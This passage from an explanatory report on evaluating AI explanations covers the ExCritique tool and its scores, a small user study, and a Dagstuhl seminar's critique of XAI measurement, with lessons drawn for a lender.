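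Hossain and colleagues then built ExCritique, an interactive tool for exploring explanations and their scores. The explanations came from a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images and justifies its answers in words. The tool shows three scores from 0 to 1. Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms. Concept attribution is the share of relevant objects and ideas in the image that the explanation mentions. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer compared with the other options:

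contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all the options

A program removes the answer options from the explanation before a language model estimates the support, so merely repeating the answer does not raise the score.

In one example, the model described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as "symbiotic" when the correct answer was "competitive". Its explanation scored 0.915 for supporting the wrong answer and 0.995 for supporting the right one, so its contrastiveness was 0.915/(0.915 + 0.995) = 0.479. The explanation gave strong reasons for two incompatible answers, but someone who saw only the 0.479 might think it gave weak reasons. Concept attribution was a perfect 1 because the explanation mentioned both animals.

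Another explanation supported the incorrect answer that a black shirt was white, and its contrastiveness score was 0.001. Hossain and colleagues warn against treating this score as strong evidence against the explanation. The colours were the answer options, so removing them took away most of what could distinguish one answer from another. If the remaining text supported four options equally, the score would be 0.25, so a score of 0.001 probably reflects the calculation more than the quality of the reasons. The other two scores, both 0, were better grounds for rejecting the explanation, since it made claims that the image didn't support.

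Sixteen participants, 12 of them PhD students, spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-like version, looking for bad explanations and questionable scores. Five found cases where removing the answer options seemed to leave too little text to judge. Others objected that some questions used to check visual fidelity were irrelevant, or that concept attribution gave trivial and important concepts equal weight. One asked for examples of what a score of 0.5 or nearly 0 means. Because participants were asked to find problems, the study can't show how often people would question a score unprompted.

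With ExCritique, participants flagged an average of 2.4 potential problems, compared with 1.7 with the simpler version. Nobody verified that these were real problems, so the difference may partly reflect a greater readiness to object. Participants' trust in the scores didn't differ significantly between the two versions. The practical lesson for the lender is to ask vendors for individual cases as well as the average, including the lowest-scoring cases and the steps that produced each score.

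### Researchers on their own measurements

In spring 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to discuss how to evaluate explanations. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the seminar's report, includes Stumpf's summary of her talk "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?" She argues that researchers describe and measure technical qualities inconsistently, that many never test their explanations on people, and that those who do lack consistent measures. In 160 publications, Timo Speith, another participant, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI, many of them overlapping or under different names.

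Speith recommends stating whether a person is supposed to understand the explanation, the output or the model. This distinction matters in the tasks that Bell and colleagues set, where predicting one student's result concerns an output, while naming the most important feature overall concerns the model. Participants who confused the two gave wrong answers for reasons unrelated to how readable the model was, which a single score for "understanding" would have hidden.

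A third participant, Nava Tintarev, pointed out that researchers rarely repeat one another's studies. The two fraud studies are a partial exception, and their conflicting findings on the risk score suggest that a single result may not replicate.

Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring how well people understand a system and how well they think they do, because overconfident users may rely on it too much and underconfident ones too little. They also advise analysing questions separately instead of adding up the correct answers. The lender could ask each officer to give the main reason behind a refusal and say how confident they are in that answer. It should worry most when officers are sure of a wrong reason, because they will pass it on to applicants without checking.
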